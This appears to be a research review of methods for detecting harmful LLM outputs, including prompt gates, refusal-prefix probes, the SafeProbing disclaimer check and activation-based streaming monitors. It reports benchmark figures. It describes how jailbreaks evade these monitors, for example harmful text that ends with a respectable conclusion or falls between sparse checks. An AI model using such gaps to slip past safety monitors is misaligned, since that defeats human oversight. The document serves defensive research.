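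About three quarters of the prompts had the same outcome all 20 times, which is fairly encouraging for gates. If only full compliance counts as harmful, the share of prompts with mixed outcomes drops to 11.4%, and the more common outcome covers 97.6% of a prompt's responses on average. A gate that knew the usual outcome for every prompt would then be wrong about only 2.4% of the responses. This error rate is low partly because the models rarely complied. By one judge's count, Llama complied in 5.9% of its responses.

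Some of the variation comes from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical text. When Larsen kept only the responses on which two judges agreed, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models that both judges had labelled. The remaining variation is concentrated in areas where it is unclear what counts as harm. Of 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. These were all plain requests, and jailbreaks may behave differently.

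Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on hidden states at the prompt tokens to predict whether the model would answer or refuse. They used held-out examples to set a confidence threshold above which the probe should be right at least 90% of the time, and the probe made no prediction below it. On WildJailbreak, the probe made a prediction for 83% of the prompts and was right on more than 90% of those.

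This is probably close to a best case, because Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse malicious requests. The probe also predicted whether the model would refuse, not whether its output would be harmful. On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, where the model reasoned aloud before deciding whether to answer, the probe was confident on only 15% and 44% of the questions. Its predictions were slightly less accurate for longer outputs.

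The prompt determines the response less in reasoning models, since they write a chain of thought before the answer and can change course while writing it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four such models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

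For many prompts in all four models, scores varied much less among answers from the same reasoning chain than among all answers to the prompt. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the finished reasoning practically settled the outcome. This almost directly measures what the information argument describes, because the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is exactly $q_t(1-q_t)$.

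To find out when the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the chains after each sentence and had the model finish them ten times. They tested two models on 32 prompts each, chosen because different chains for the same prompt had led to opposite outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually over the whole chain, so a check after the first sentence would suit the DeepSeek model but come too early for this one. Because the prompts were chosen for their opposite outcomes, the experiment doesn't show how common such reversals are.

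The likely outcome can also change at a single token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) estimated outcome probabilities at each token of a response by substituting likely alternatives and generating many continuations. They used GPT-3.5, a much older model, on reasoning and general-knowledge tasks rather than safety tests. On one trivia question, the correct answer remained the most likely outcome until token 34, when a wrong answer suddenly became most likely. If harmful responses sometimes shift in the same way, a monitor that checks at fixed points can check just before the shift and miss it until the next check.

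Refusals are easier to spot. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5 refused 91 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals opened with the same words, so a few tokens were enough to recognise them. The openings vary more when sampling is more random. At temperature 2, which is unusually high, 43% of the responses to refused prompts differed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those did not match any known refusal opening.

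### One set of prompts, seven models

These experiments mostly test whether a model will refuse. Mishra and colleagues made the comparison that matters most for a gate, between the label on the prompt and the harmfulness of the response. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, then used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify whether each response complied with a malicious intent. After they dropped a few unclear cases, 41,944 prompt-response pairs remained.

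The two labels matched on only 50.46% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06.

Nearly all the disagreement came from safe responses to prompts labeled malicious. About 53% of the prompts had this label, but at least 93% of the responses to them were safe. The totals also imply that 96% to 98% of the harmful responses came from these prompts. A gate that reproduced the prompt labels perfectly would therefore have prevented almost all the harmful responses, but only about 7% of the responses it prevented would have been harmful.

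Whether a prompt led to a harmful response depended heavily on the model. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, 159 from exactly one, and 18 from all seven. Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful responses 1.5% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 6.2% of the time. A gate that doesn't account for which model it protects has to be strict enough for the model most likely to respond harmfully.

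That is a good argument against using one universal gate, but an operator can train a gate for a particular model. We can't tell from the corpus how well that would work, because each model answered each prompt only once. If Gemma's one answer to a prompt was harmful, the prompt might get a harmful answer every time or only occasionally.

The 50.46% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the prompt label "malicious" has two meanings. For the 520 malicious prompts from AdvBench, it means that the user asks for something harmful. The other 2,658, or 84% of the malicious prompts, come from two collections of *prompt injections*, texts written to override a model's instructions. An injection doesn't have to ask for anything dangerous, so a safe answer to one isn't much evidence that gates misjudge harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge the two meanings but don't give separate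 agreement figures for them.

The response labels are somewhat more reliable. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, and the judge agreed with one on 95% and with the other on 93%. But one person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other only 103, so the number of harmful responses depends quite a lot on who labels them. The prompt labels matched the judge's labels on 62.8% of this sample. The judge marked 15.5% of the sample as harmful, about four times the share in the whole corpus, so this agreement rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for the whole corpus.

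### How much the response adds

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned five text classifiers on prompts together with full responses, and tested each with and without the response. All figures in the table are for predicting harmful responses, where random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.036.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, with response | Precision, prompt alone | Precision, with response |
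|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |

Every classifier did better with the response. With the prompt alone, more than half of even the best classifier's alarms were false. Llama Guard had the highest score with the response and was close to random without it.

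The prompts contain some useful information despite Llama Guard's result, since LAYA reached 0.510 on them. All five classifiers had trained with full responses, so testing them on prompts alone put them at a disadvantage. A classifier trained on prompts alone to predict response labels might close part of the gap. Mishra and colleagues didn't train one, so their experiment shows that the response helps, but not how much a well-trained gate would lose without it.

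They also tested the classifiers on partial responses, in 10% increments. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard was at roughly 0.78. For the other four, most of the improvement came in the first 10% of the response. None of the classifiers had been trained on partial responses, so one built for early decisions might need even less.

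A percentage is an awkward unit for a live monitor because the response's final length is unknown until the model finishes writing. In a 1,000-token answer, 30% is 300 tokens, which could expose a lot of text.

Mishra and colleagues also scored each classifier only at fixed lengths, not in a monitor that checks repeatedly and stops at the first alarm. They therefore have no figures for how many harmless answers such a monitor would cut off, how many harmful ones it would miss, or how much harmful text users would see. Each extra check is another chance of a false alarm, so the monitor would probably have lower precision than the same classifier at a single fixed length.

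### When the request is enough

A gate can still be the right choice when some mistakes are much worse than others. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of letting a harmful response through and $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If missing a harmful response is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, it makes sense to block whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. A request about making a biological weapon could exceed that threshold on the prompt alone. Waiting for the response would improve the forecast, but the user might read something dangerous before it is blocked. Mishra and colleagues generally favour waiting, but suggest keeping prompt gates for the most severe categories.

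The user's stated intent is another reason to look at the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI policy under which the model should refuse a user who clearly intends harm, such as someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it. A monitor that reads only the response can't apply this rule, because the answer looks harmless. An *exchange classifier* (a guard model that judges the response together with its prompt) could apply it, so the rule is a better reason to read the prompt than to decide before the response begins.

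### Training on the safety of the answer

Yuan and colleagues mostly argue against judging safety by the prompt. Traditional safety training teaches a model to divide requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. They show how brittle this can be with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, even though a full answer to either would have been equally useful to someone planning harm.

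Many questions in biology and computer security are *dual-use*, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful applications. The danger often depends on how much practical detail the answer contains, so judging only the request means either refusing legitimate users or helping malicious ones.

*Safe-completion* training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one grader then scores each response for safety, $s$, and another for helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

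$$r = h \cdot s.$$

As a hypothetical example, a complete but dangerous answer might score $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ and earn a reward of 0. A curt refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ would earn 0.1, and a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ would earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. Useful alternatives also count as help, so a good refusal can earn a high reward.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, against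 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

GPT-5 Thinking also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. These gains are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison because the two models differ in much more than their safety training. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models.

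Safe-completion training makes prompt gates less attractive, because a gate that blocks a suspicious request also blocks any safe and useful answer the model could have given. The training may also make early monitoring harder. A standard refusal is recognizable from its first few words, but a safe overview can start much like a dangerous answer and differ only when it reaches the practical details. In such cases, $q_t$ would remain uncertain for longer, and a monitor would have to read further to tell them apart.

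## Probes that append a short phrase and read the model's probabilities

The probabilities of tokens that the model never writes can be evidence for a monitor. If a model starts its answer with "Sure" but had given "Sorry" a 20% chance, the request is more suspicious than one where "Sorry" had almost no chance.

Two similar methods extend this idea with probe phrases. Prefix Probing (Yang et al.) estimates whether the model leans towards refusing a prompt, while SafeProbing (Zhao et al.) estimates whether the text written so far is harmful.

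### Using only the first tokens

The methods that need the least compute append nothing to the prompt. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, first had Llama 2 generate 100 responses to each of 200 prompts and counted the refusals. Toxic prompts drew far more refusals than harmless ones, but generating 100 responses per request takes too much compute to be practical. They then used the model's raw score for "I" as the first token of the response, since Llama 2's refusals often start with that word. This score separated toxic prompts from harmless ones slightly better than the refusal counts did, with an AUPRC of 0.838 against 0.793.

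The final detector, MULI, takes a weighted sum of the first-token scores for the whole vocabulary, and training pushes most of the weights to zero. On the ToxicChat dataset, it caught 42.5% of toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while an early version of Llama Guard caught 5.25%. The test set has only 4,721 harmless prompts, so that rate means about five false alarms, and a few unusual prompts could change the result a lot. The comparison is more reliable at a false-positive rate of 1%, where MULI caught 81.2% and Llama Guard caught 49.7%. MULI had the advantage of training on other prompts from ToxicChat.

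Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, ignore which word comes first and measure only how confident the model is about it:

$$c = \max_v \frac{e^{\ell_v/\theta}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u/\theta}},$$

where $\ell_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$ and $\theta$ is a temperature chosen on training data. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, treats low confidence as a sign of a jailbreak, on the theory that a jailbreak pulls the model in two directions. It also puts a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, which raises confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. The cost is tiny. A batch that took 394 seconds without the detector took 396 seconds with it.

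The added sentence is essential on some models. Against one family of jailbreaks, it raised the AUROC from 0.17 to 0.80 on Vicuna-7B and from 0.05 to 0.94 on Vicuna-13B, two older open models. The scores without it are far below the 0.5 of random guessing, which means the jailbreaks usually produced *more* confident openings than harmless prompts did. This makes sense because the attacks were designed to make a cooperative opening very probable.

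Confidence is an ambiguous signal because a firm refusal and an eager agreement can both score high. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, keep more information by giving a trained classifier the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five response positions. These 250 numbers are available only after the model has generated a few tokens of its response.

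### Prefix Probing: agreement against refusal

Prefix Probing removes the ambiguity by comparing specific openings. It has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusing phrases and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of agreeing ones, and gives a prompt $X$ the score

$$s(X) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\log P(r \mid X)}{|r|} \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{\log P(a \mid X)}{|a|},$$

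where $|r|$ and $|a|$ are the phrases' lengths in tokens. Dividing by length prevents long phrases from scoring low just because they are long. If the refusing phrases average −0.4 per token and the agreeing ones −2.9, the score is 2.5. The system blocks the prompt when the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

Obvious candidates for the phrases are "Sure, I'll explain in detail." and "Sorry, I can't assist with this request." Yang and colleagues tried a hand-written set like this, but they also built a search that finds phrases for each model automatically. It rates a phrase $p$ by

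$$\Delta(p) = \mu_{\text{harmless}}(p) - \mu_{\text{harmful}}(p),$$

where $\mu$ is the phrase's average log-probability per token after a set of sample prompts. A phrase with a large positive $\Delta$ is much likelier after harmless prompts, and one with a large negative $\Delta$ is much likelier after harmful ones. The search is a *beam search*, which extends several candidates at once and drops the weakest at each step:

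1. Start with an empty phrase and find the likeliest next tokens after 30 harmful and 30 harmless sample prompts.
2. Append each of these tokens to make new candidate phrases, and compute $\Delta$ for each.
3. Keep the candidates with the largest $\Delta$ in either direction, making sure that both directions are represented.
4. Repeat up to a maximum length, then choose five agreeing and five refusing phrases, with some light filtering by hand.

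How much the search helps depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-72B, the AUROC rose only from 0.912 with hand-written phrases to 0.915 with the phrases found by the search. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.685 to 0.871, and on Qwen3-8B from 0.299 to 0.840. The hand-written phrases were worse than guessing on Qwen3-8B, probably because it is a reasoning model and doesn't usually start with "Sure" or "Sorry". Yang and colleagues also found that phrases transfer poorly between reasoning models and ordinary chat models, so an operator would need to repeat the search for a new model.

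The phrases discovered for Qwen2.5-72B are unsurprising, such as "Sure!Here's" and "I strongly discourage", but some of those for Qwen3-8B are strange. Its "agreeing" phrases all begin with the fragment "Câm", and its "refusing" phrases include "Harming" and "Hateful". A word like "Harming" may be more likely after a prompt about harm, whether or not the model would refuse. For models with phrases like these, the score may therefore measure the prompt's topic as much as any tendency to refuse.

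With prefix caching, scoring all ten phrases took 3 to 15 milliseconds on the eight models tested, compared with 24 to 246 milliseconds without it. Using fewer phrases can save more time. On Qwen2.5-72B, one pair took 5 milliseconds and reached an AUROC of 0.877, while all five pairs took 14 milliseconds and reached 0.915.

Yang and colleagues compared Prefix Probing with several guard models on five datasets. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

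| Test set | Prefix Probing on Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3Guard-8B | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful/Harmless Instructions | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.3 | 68.6 | 72.1 | 79.2 |
| Aegis | 87.9 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 64.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 81.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 76.8 |
| **Average** | 86.1 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 78.9 |

Prefix Probing can match dedicated guards without a trained classifier, which is impressive, but its narrow lead over Qwen3Guard comes from the OpenAI Moderation set. On the other four sets, Qwen3Guard averages 89.9% and Prefix Probing 87.9%. Qwen3Guard's biggest lead is on WildGuardTest, which Yang and colleagues included to test jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak makes agreement more probable, which lowers the Prefix Probing score on prompts that should score high.

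The average F1 also varied by model, with 86.1% on Qwen2.5-72B but only 78.6% on Qwen3-32B. Asking each model directly whether the prompt was unsafe gave an F1 between 82.9% and 86.7%, so on most models the phrases detect unsafe prompts nearly as well as a direct question, without requiring the model to write out a verdict.

In the same experiments, Free Jailbreak Detection averaged only 65.7% to 77.1%. The comparison is slightly unfair because Chen and colleagues designed the method to find jailbreaks, while most of these datasets test for harmful content in general. Yang and colleagues also ran it at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But tuning the temperature would probably not close the gap, since it added only about 1 to 5 points of AUROC in Chen and colleagues' own tests once the extra sentence was in place.

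### Why Prefix Probing is a prompt-time gate

Prefix Probing scores the prompt. The appended phrases look like the start of a response, but the user never sees them, and the score is final before the real response begins. If the model answers the same prompt twice, once with a refusal and once with instructions, the score is the same both times.

Prefix Probing's score also rises with the probability of refusal, so it flags most strongly the prompts that the model was most likely to refuse anyway. It is most useful for requests that the model will probably refuse but might still answer. Han and colleagues' SafeSwitch does nearly the opposite, multiplying the probability of harm by the probability that the model will comply.

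Yang and colleagues tried to measure how often models recognise a risk and answer anyway. They asked each model whether the harmful prompts in the OpenAI Moderation set were unsafe, separately let it respond to them as usual, and scored the responses with an automatic judge. For about 5% of these prompts, the model called the prompt unsafe but also wrote a toxic response to it. They take this as evidence that models need a separate detection step, which seems right. It also means that a gate relying on the model's own recognition prevents a harmful answer for only about 5% of ordinary harmful prompts. The share could be much higher for jailbreaks, which the experiment didn't test separately.

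*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) has the same limit. It tracks how the model's uncertainty about the next token changes over the prompt, and explicitly excludes the question of whether a jailbreak succeeds.

### SafeProbing: testing a disclaimer during the response

Zhao and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models sometimes write a harmful answer and then add a warning that it is illegal or unethical. They infer that the model still represents the harm while writing, but continues because that keeps the text fluent. SafeProbing tests for this representation without waiting for the model to write a warning.

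At a checkpoint, the system copies the conversation up to the current token and appends "Note that this is". It then measures the average loss on the words "illegal and unethical":

$$L_t = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P\big(d_i \mid X,\, y_{\le t},\, u,\, d_{<i}\big),$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the response prefix, $u$ is the phrase "Note that this is", and $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A *low* loss means that the disclaimer fits the text and is a sign of harm. If the loss is below 2.0 at any checkpoint, the system stops the response and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it discards the phrase and continues.

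Suppose that each of the three words is one token and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. The loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.6 + \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.7) \approx \tfrac{1}{3}(0.51 + 0.11 + 0.36) \approx 0.32,$$

so the system stops the response. The threshold is less strict than it may sound. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.135 per token, so the system intervenes even when the model would probably have continued with something else. Harmless text usually stays far from this value. In an answer to an arithmetic problem about overtime pay, the loss was between 8.5 and 10.0 at every point that Zhao and colleagues report.

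The unmodified model already separates harmful text from harmless text fairly well, and Zhao and colleagues widen the gap with a small amount of fine-tuning. They use 600 labelled responses from a dataset called SafeRLHF, 200 ordinary harmless responses, and 100 refusals labelled harmless. The refusals matter because they teach the monitor that a harmful request followed by "I can't help" is safe. The training computes the loss $L$ over the entire disclaimer, including "Note that this is", and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

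$$f(L) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta L}}.$$

It then minimises the squared difference between $f(L)$ and the label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly $f$ falls as the loss rises. Once a harmless example has a high loss, $f$ is almost flat, so training does little to raise the loss further. Training on another 100 ordinary examples in the usual way helps keep the model from changing too much.

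The fine-tuned model only runs the checks. The original model still writes the response, so the training can't make the answers worse.

### Results, and why the timing matters

Zhao and colleagues tested SafeProbing on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They checked a random 20% of decoding steps and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the final outputs. With SafeProbing, the average share of safe outputs rose from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral. Asking the model to assess its own finished response instead gave 80.1% on Qwen and 93.6% on Mistral.

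The timing of the check made a large difference on Qwen. The table shows the percentage of safe outputs for three of the jailbreak sets.

| Checks | Qwen, AutoDAN-Turbo | Qwen, ReNeLLM | Qwen, DRA | Mistral, AutoDAN-Turbo | Mistral, ReNeLLM | Mistral, DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 15.6 |
| At the end only | 28.8 | 33.1 | 61.5 | 86.9 | 75.6 | 91.0 |
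| 5% of steps | 93.1 | 81.5 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 93.7 | 98.1 |
| 20% of steps | 96.0 | 87.9 | 95.6 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 98.3 |

Zhao and colleagues' examples suggest why a check can do so badly even when it is run on the complete response. In a response to a request for a guide to identity theft, the loss was 4.37 after the introduction and fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 in the harmful passages. It rose again to 5.29 in the final paragraph, which was about how organisations can protect themselves. In another example, the loss jumped to 5.91 right after the model wrote its own disclaimer.

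The probe measures whether a disclaimer would fit as the next sentence, so it is sensitive to the last few lines and can miss harm further back. A jailbroken model's harmful response can therefore pass the check if it ends with a respectable conclusion, unless an earlier check has already stopped it. The effect is much weaker on Mistral, where a check at the end still left 76% to 91% of outputs safe.

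The identity-theft example also shows a difference between SafeProbing and Prefix Probing. The request was plainly harmful, but the loss stayed above the threshold until the response contained harmful content.

Zhao and colleagues count an output as safe if the system ends up replacing it with a refusal, even though a user of a streaming service might have read it by then, so their figures don't measure exposed text. If the system chooses steps independently, a given stretch of 20 tokens has a 36% chance of containing no check when the system checks 5% of steps, and about a 1% chance when it checks 20%. A short harmful passage could therefore get through unchecked, though most harmful answers to these requests are long enough for the monitor to check them several times.

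The results are less consistent on other models. On a smaller set of malicious requests, one of the jailbreaks left only 75% of outputs safe on Llama-3.1-8B, 69% on Qwen3-8B and 61% on GLM-4-9B, even with fine-tuning. The same jailbreak left at least 93% safe on the two main models.

### False alarms, speed and the second model

On XSTest's harmless questions, SafeProbing caused 18 refusals on Qwen and 11 on Mistral, while two competing methods caused between 37 and 193. General helpfulness scores barely changed (from 4.64 to 4.63 out of 5 on Qwen), so the monitor can't have cut off many ordinary answers.

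These are good results, but XSTest consists of short questions. Long, harmless text about wrongdoing, such as a history of a famous fraud or an article warning readers about a scam, would be a harder test because "Note that this is illegal and unethical" would fit naturally into either.

Checking 20% of steps made Qwen's responses take 1.48 times as long, and checking 5% made them take 1.12 times as long. Zhao and colleagues describe their overhead as lower than that of existing detection methods, but this is true only of the lighter settings. Self-assessment of the finished response took 1.30 times as long, less than the 20% setting used for the main results. The 5% setting looks like the better choice, since its detection is only a few points lower.

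The speed also depends on the second model. The fine-tuning uses *LoRA*, which adds a small set of trained weights to the original ones, so the operator doesn't have to store another complete model. But these weights change how the model computes keys and values, so the monitoring model can't simply reuse the KV cache of the model writing the response and needs its own, as a separate guard model does.

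An operator could avoid fine-tuning by running the probe on the original model. On the three jailbreak sets in the table, this lowered the average share of safe outputs from 93.1% to 90.3% for Qwen and from 97.8% to 87.4% for Mistral, with slightly more refusals on XSTest. Raising the threshold to 2.5 brought both models to 93.1%, but XSTest refusals rose to 38 for Qwen and 51 for Mistral. Fine-tuning seems well worth doing for Mistral and optional for Qwen.

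### Harms that the phrase doesn't name

A disclaimer about illegality fits a hacking tutorial better than it fits harmful text that breaks no law, such as encouragement of an eating disorder or bad medical advice. The word "unethical" covers some of these cases, but the probe depends on the model assigning a high probability to the whole phrase.

The exact wording matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues measured the lowest loss in each of Qwen's responses to one set of jailbreaks, using four different endings for the disclaimer:

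| Ending | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| illegal and unethical | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| against the law | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| unethical and dangerous | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| not allowed and harmful | 4.39 | 4.41 |

With a threshold of 2.0, "against the law" would miss more than half of these responses, although it means much the same as "illegal". The probe apparently depends on how common a phrase is and on what it means. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "illegal and unethical" detects harm best, but they don't report losses on harmless text for the other phrases. A phrase with a high loss on harmful text could still work with a higher threshold if its loss on harmless text were even higher.

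SafeProbing may also do worse outside AdvBench, the source of every request in the jailbreak tests. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, it raised the share of safe outputs on Qwen from 86.2% to 91.0%, which means it stopped only about a third of the harmful responses, compared with about 93% in the jailbreak tests. On Mistral, it stopped about 80% on HEx-PHI and 95% on AdvBench requests without a jailbreak, so the absence of a jailbreak doesn't explain the difference. A breakdown by type of harm would show whether the phrase causes the drop, but Zhao and colleagues don't provide one.

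*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by appending text that doesn't name any harm. It inserts the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Safety training teaches models to refuse at this position, so inserting the tokens in the middle of a harmful response often triggers a refusal. About every 100 tokens, the system copies the response, adds these tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the continuation contains a refusal, the system returns the refusal to the user and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy. The model writing the response also runs the check, so it can reuse its KV cache.

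Zhang and colleagues tested this by starting models off with long harmful answers written by another model. After 500 tokens of such text, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time. Inserting the formatting tokens raised refusal rates above 95% on most of the models with strong safety training, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The method worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training, because it can only bring out refusals the model has learned.

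Even on that model, the hidden states at the inserted tokens separated harmful text from harmless text almost perfectly. A second version of the method therefore skips the continuation and applies a linear probe to those states. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) also classifies a hidden state, but it trains a new token for the purpose and appends it to the finished answer. This takes roughly a thousandth of the compute needed to generate a 2,000-token response.

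## Probes on the generating model's own activations

A monitor can also check a response without appending anything. The model computes hidden states for each token it generates, and a small probe can turn them into a score before the next token appears. The probe is therefore a same-pass monitor that can raise an alarm at any point in the response.

### What a state in the middle of a response contains

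A probe that reads only the newest state still evaluates the answer in the context of the request, because attention draws on the prompt as well as the response so far. For example, if the prompt gives innocent code names to dangerous materials, a classifier that reads only the answer may not flag it. But the model has to represent what the names stand for to write a useful answer.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) applied probes trained on the original models to versions fine-tuned to communicate in character-level ciphers. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% without retraining, even though the visible text was scrambled.

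Access to the prompt can also mislead a probe. The model's activations during a refusal still contain traces of the harmful request, so a probe may learn to flag the request regardless of how the model responds. Whether this happens depends on the labels and examples used to train the probe.

### A linear probe trained on whole exchanges

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is about as simple as a monitor can be. At token $t$, Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all the layers into one long vector $\psi_t$ and compute

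$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful and $z_t$, the value before the squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, is called the *logit*. The same weights apply at every token. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

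Training the probe is harder than running it because each exchange has only one label. If the same innocent paragraph opens harmful and harmless responses equally often, training the probe to predict that label at every token pushes the paragraph's score to 0.5.

A score of 0.5 would be correct for a monitor that forecasts how the response will end, as *AERIC* does. But Cunningham and colleagues want the probe's score to stay low until harmful content appears, so they change its training in two ways.

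The first is to average the logits over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16.$$

If a window contains one token with a logit of 8 and fifteen with logits of −2, the first token alone would get a probability of harm above 0.999. The average logit over the window is −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.20, so the one unusual token doesn't set off the alarm.

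Averaging also delays real alarms. If the logits jump from −2 to 2 when the harm begins, the average takes nine tokens to rise above zero. At inference, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, which has the general form

$$\hat z_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\,\hat z_{t-1}.$$

This serves the same purpose but stores only one number per response.

The second change is to weight the tokens unequally in the loss:

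$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t \,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label for the exchange and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The weights add up to 1, and most of the weight goes to the positions where the probe's harm scores are highest. The temperature $\tau$, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how concentrated the weight is on the highest scores.

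The table shows the loss with equal weights and with the softmax weights for a short exchange whose averaged logits are −4, −4 and 3.

| True label | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

One high score at the end is enough to flag a harmful exchange, and the softmax weights hardly penalise the probe for the low scores before it. In a harmless exchange, the same high score is a false alarm that would have cut off a good answer, and the loss is about three times as large as with equal weights. The probe can't avoid the penalty by scoring everything low, because if all three logits in a harmful exchange were −4, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.02.

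### Ablations on recorded jailbreaks

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, using synthetic exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The labels were probabilities from a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the available training data didn't improve the probe.

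The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract CBRN information. None of these testers' exchanges had been used in training. Each monitor's threshold was set so that the monitor flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. An attack succeeded if the response was harmful and the monitor never flagged it.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. Using either averaging or softmax weights worked better than using neither, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

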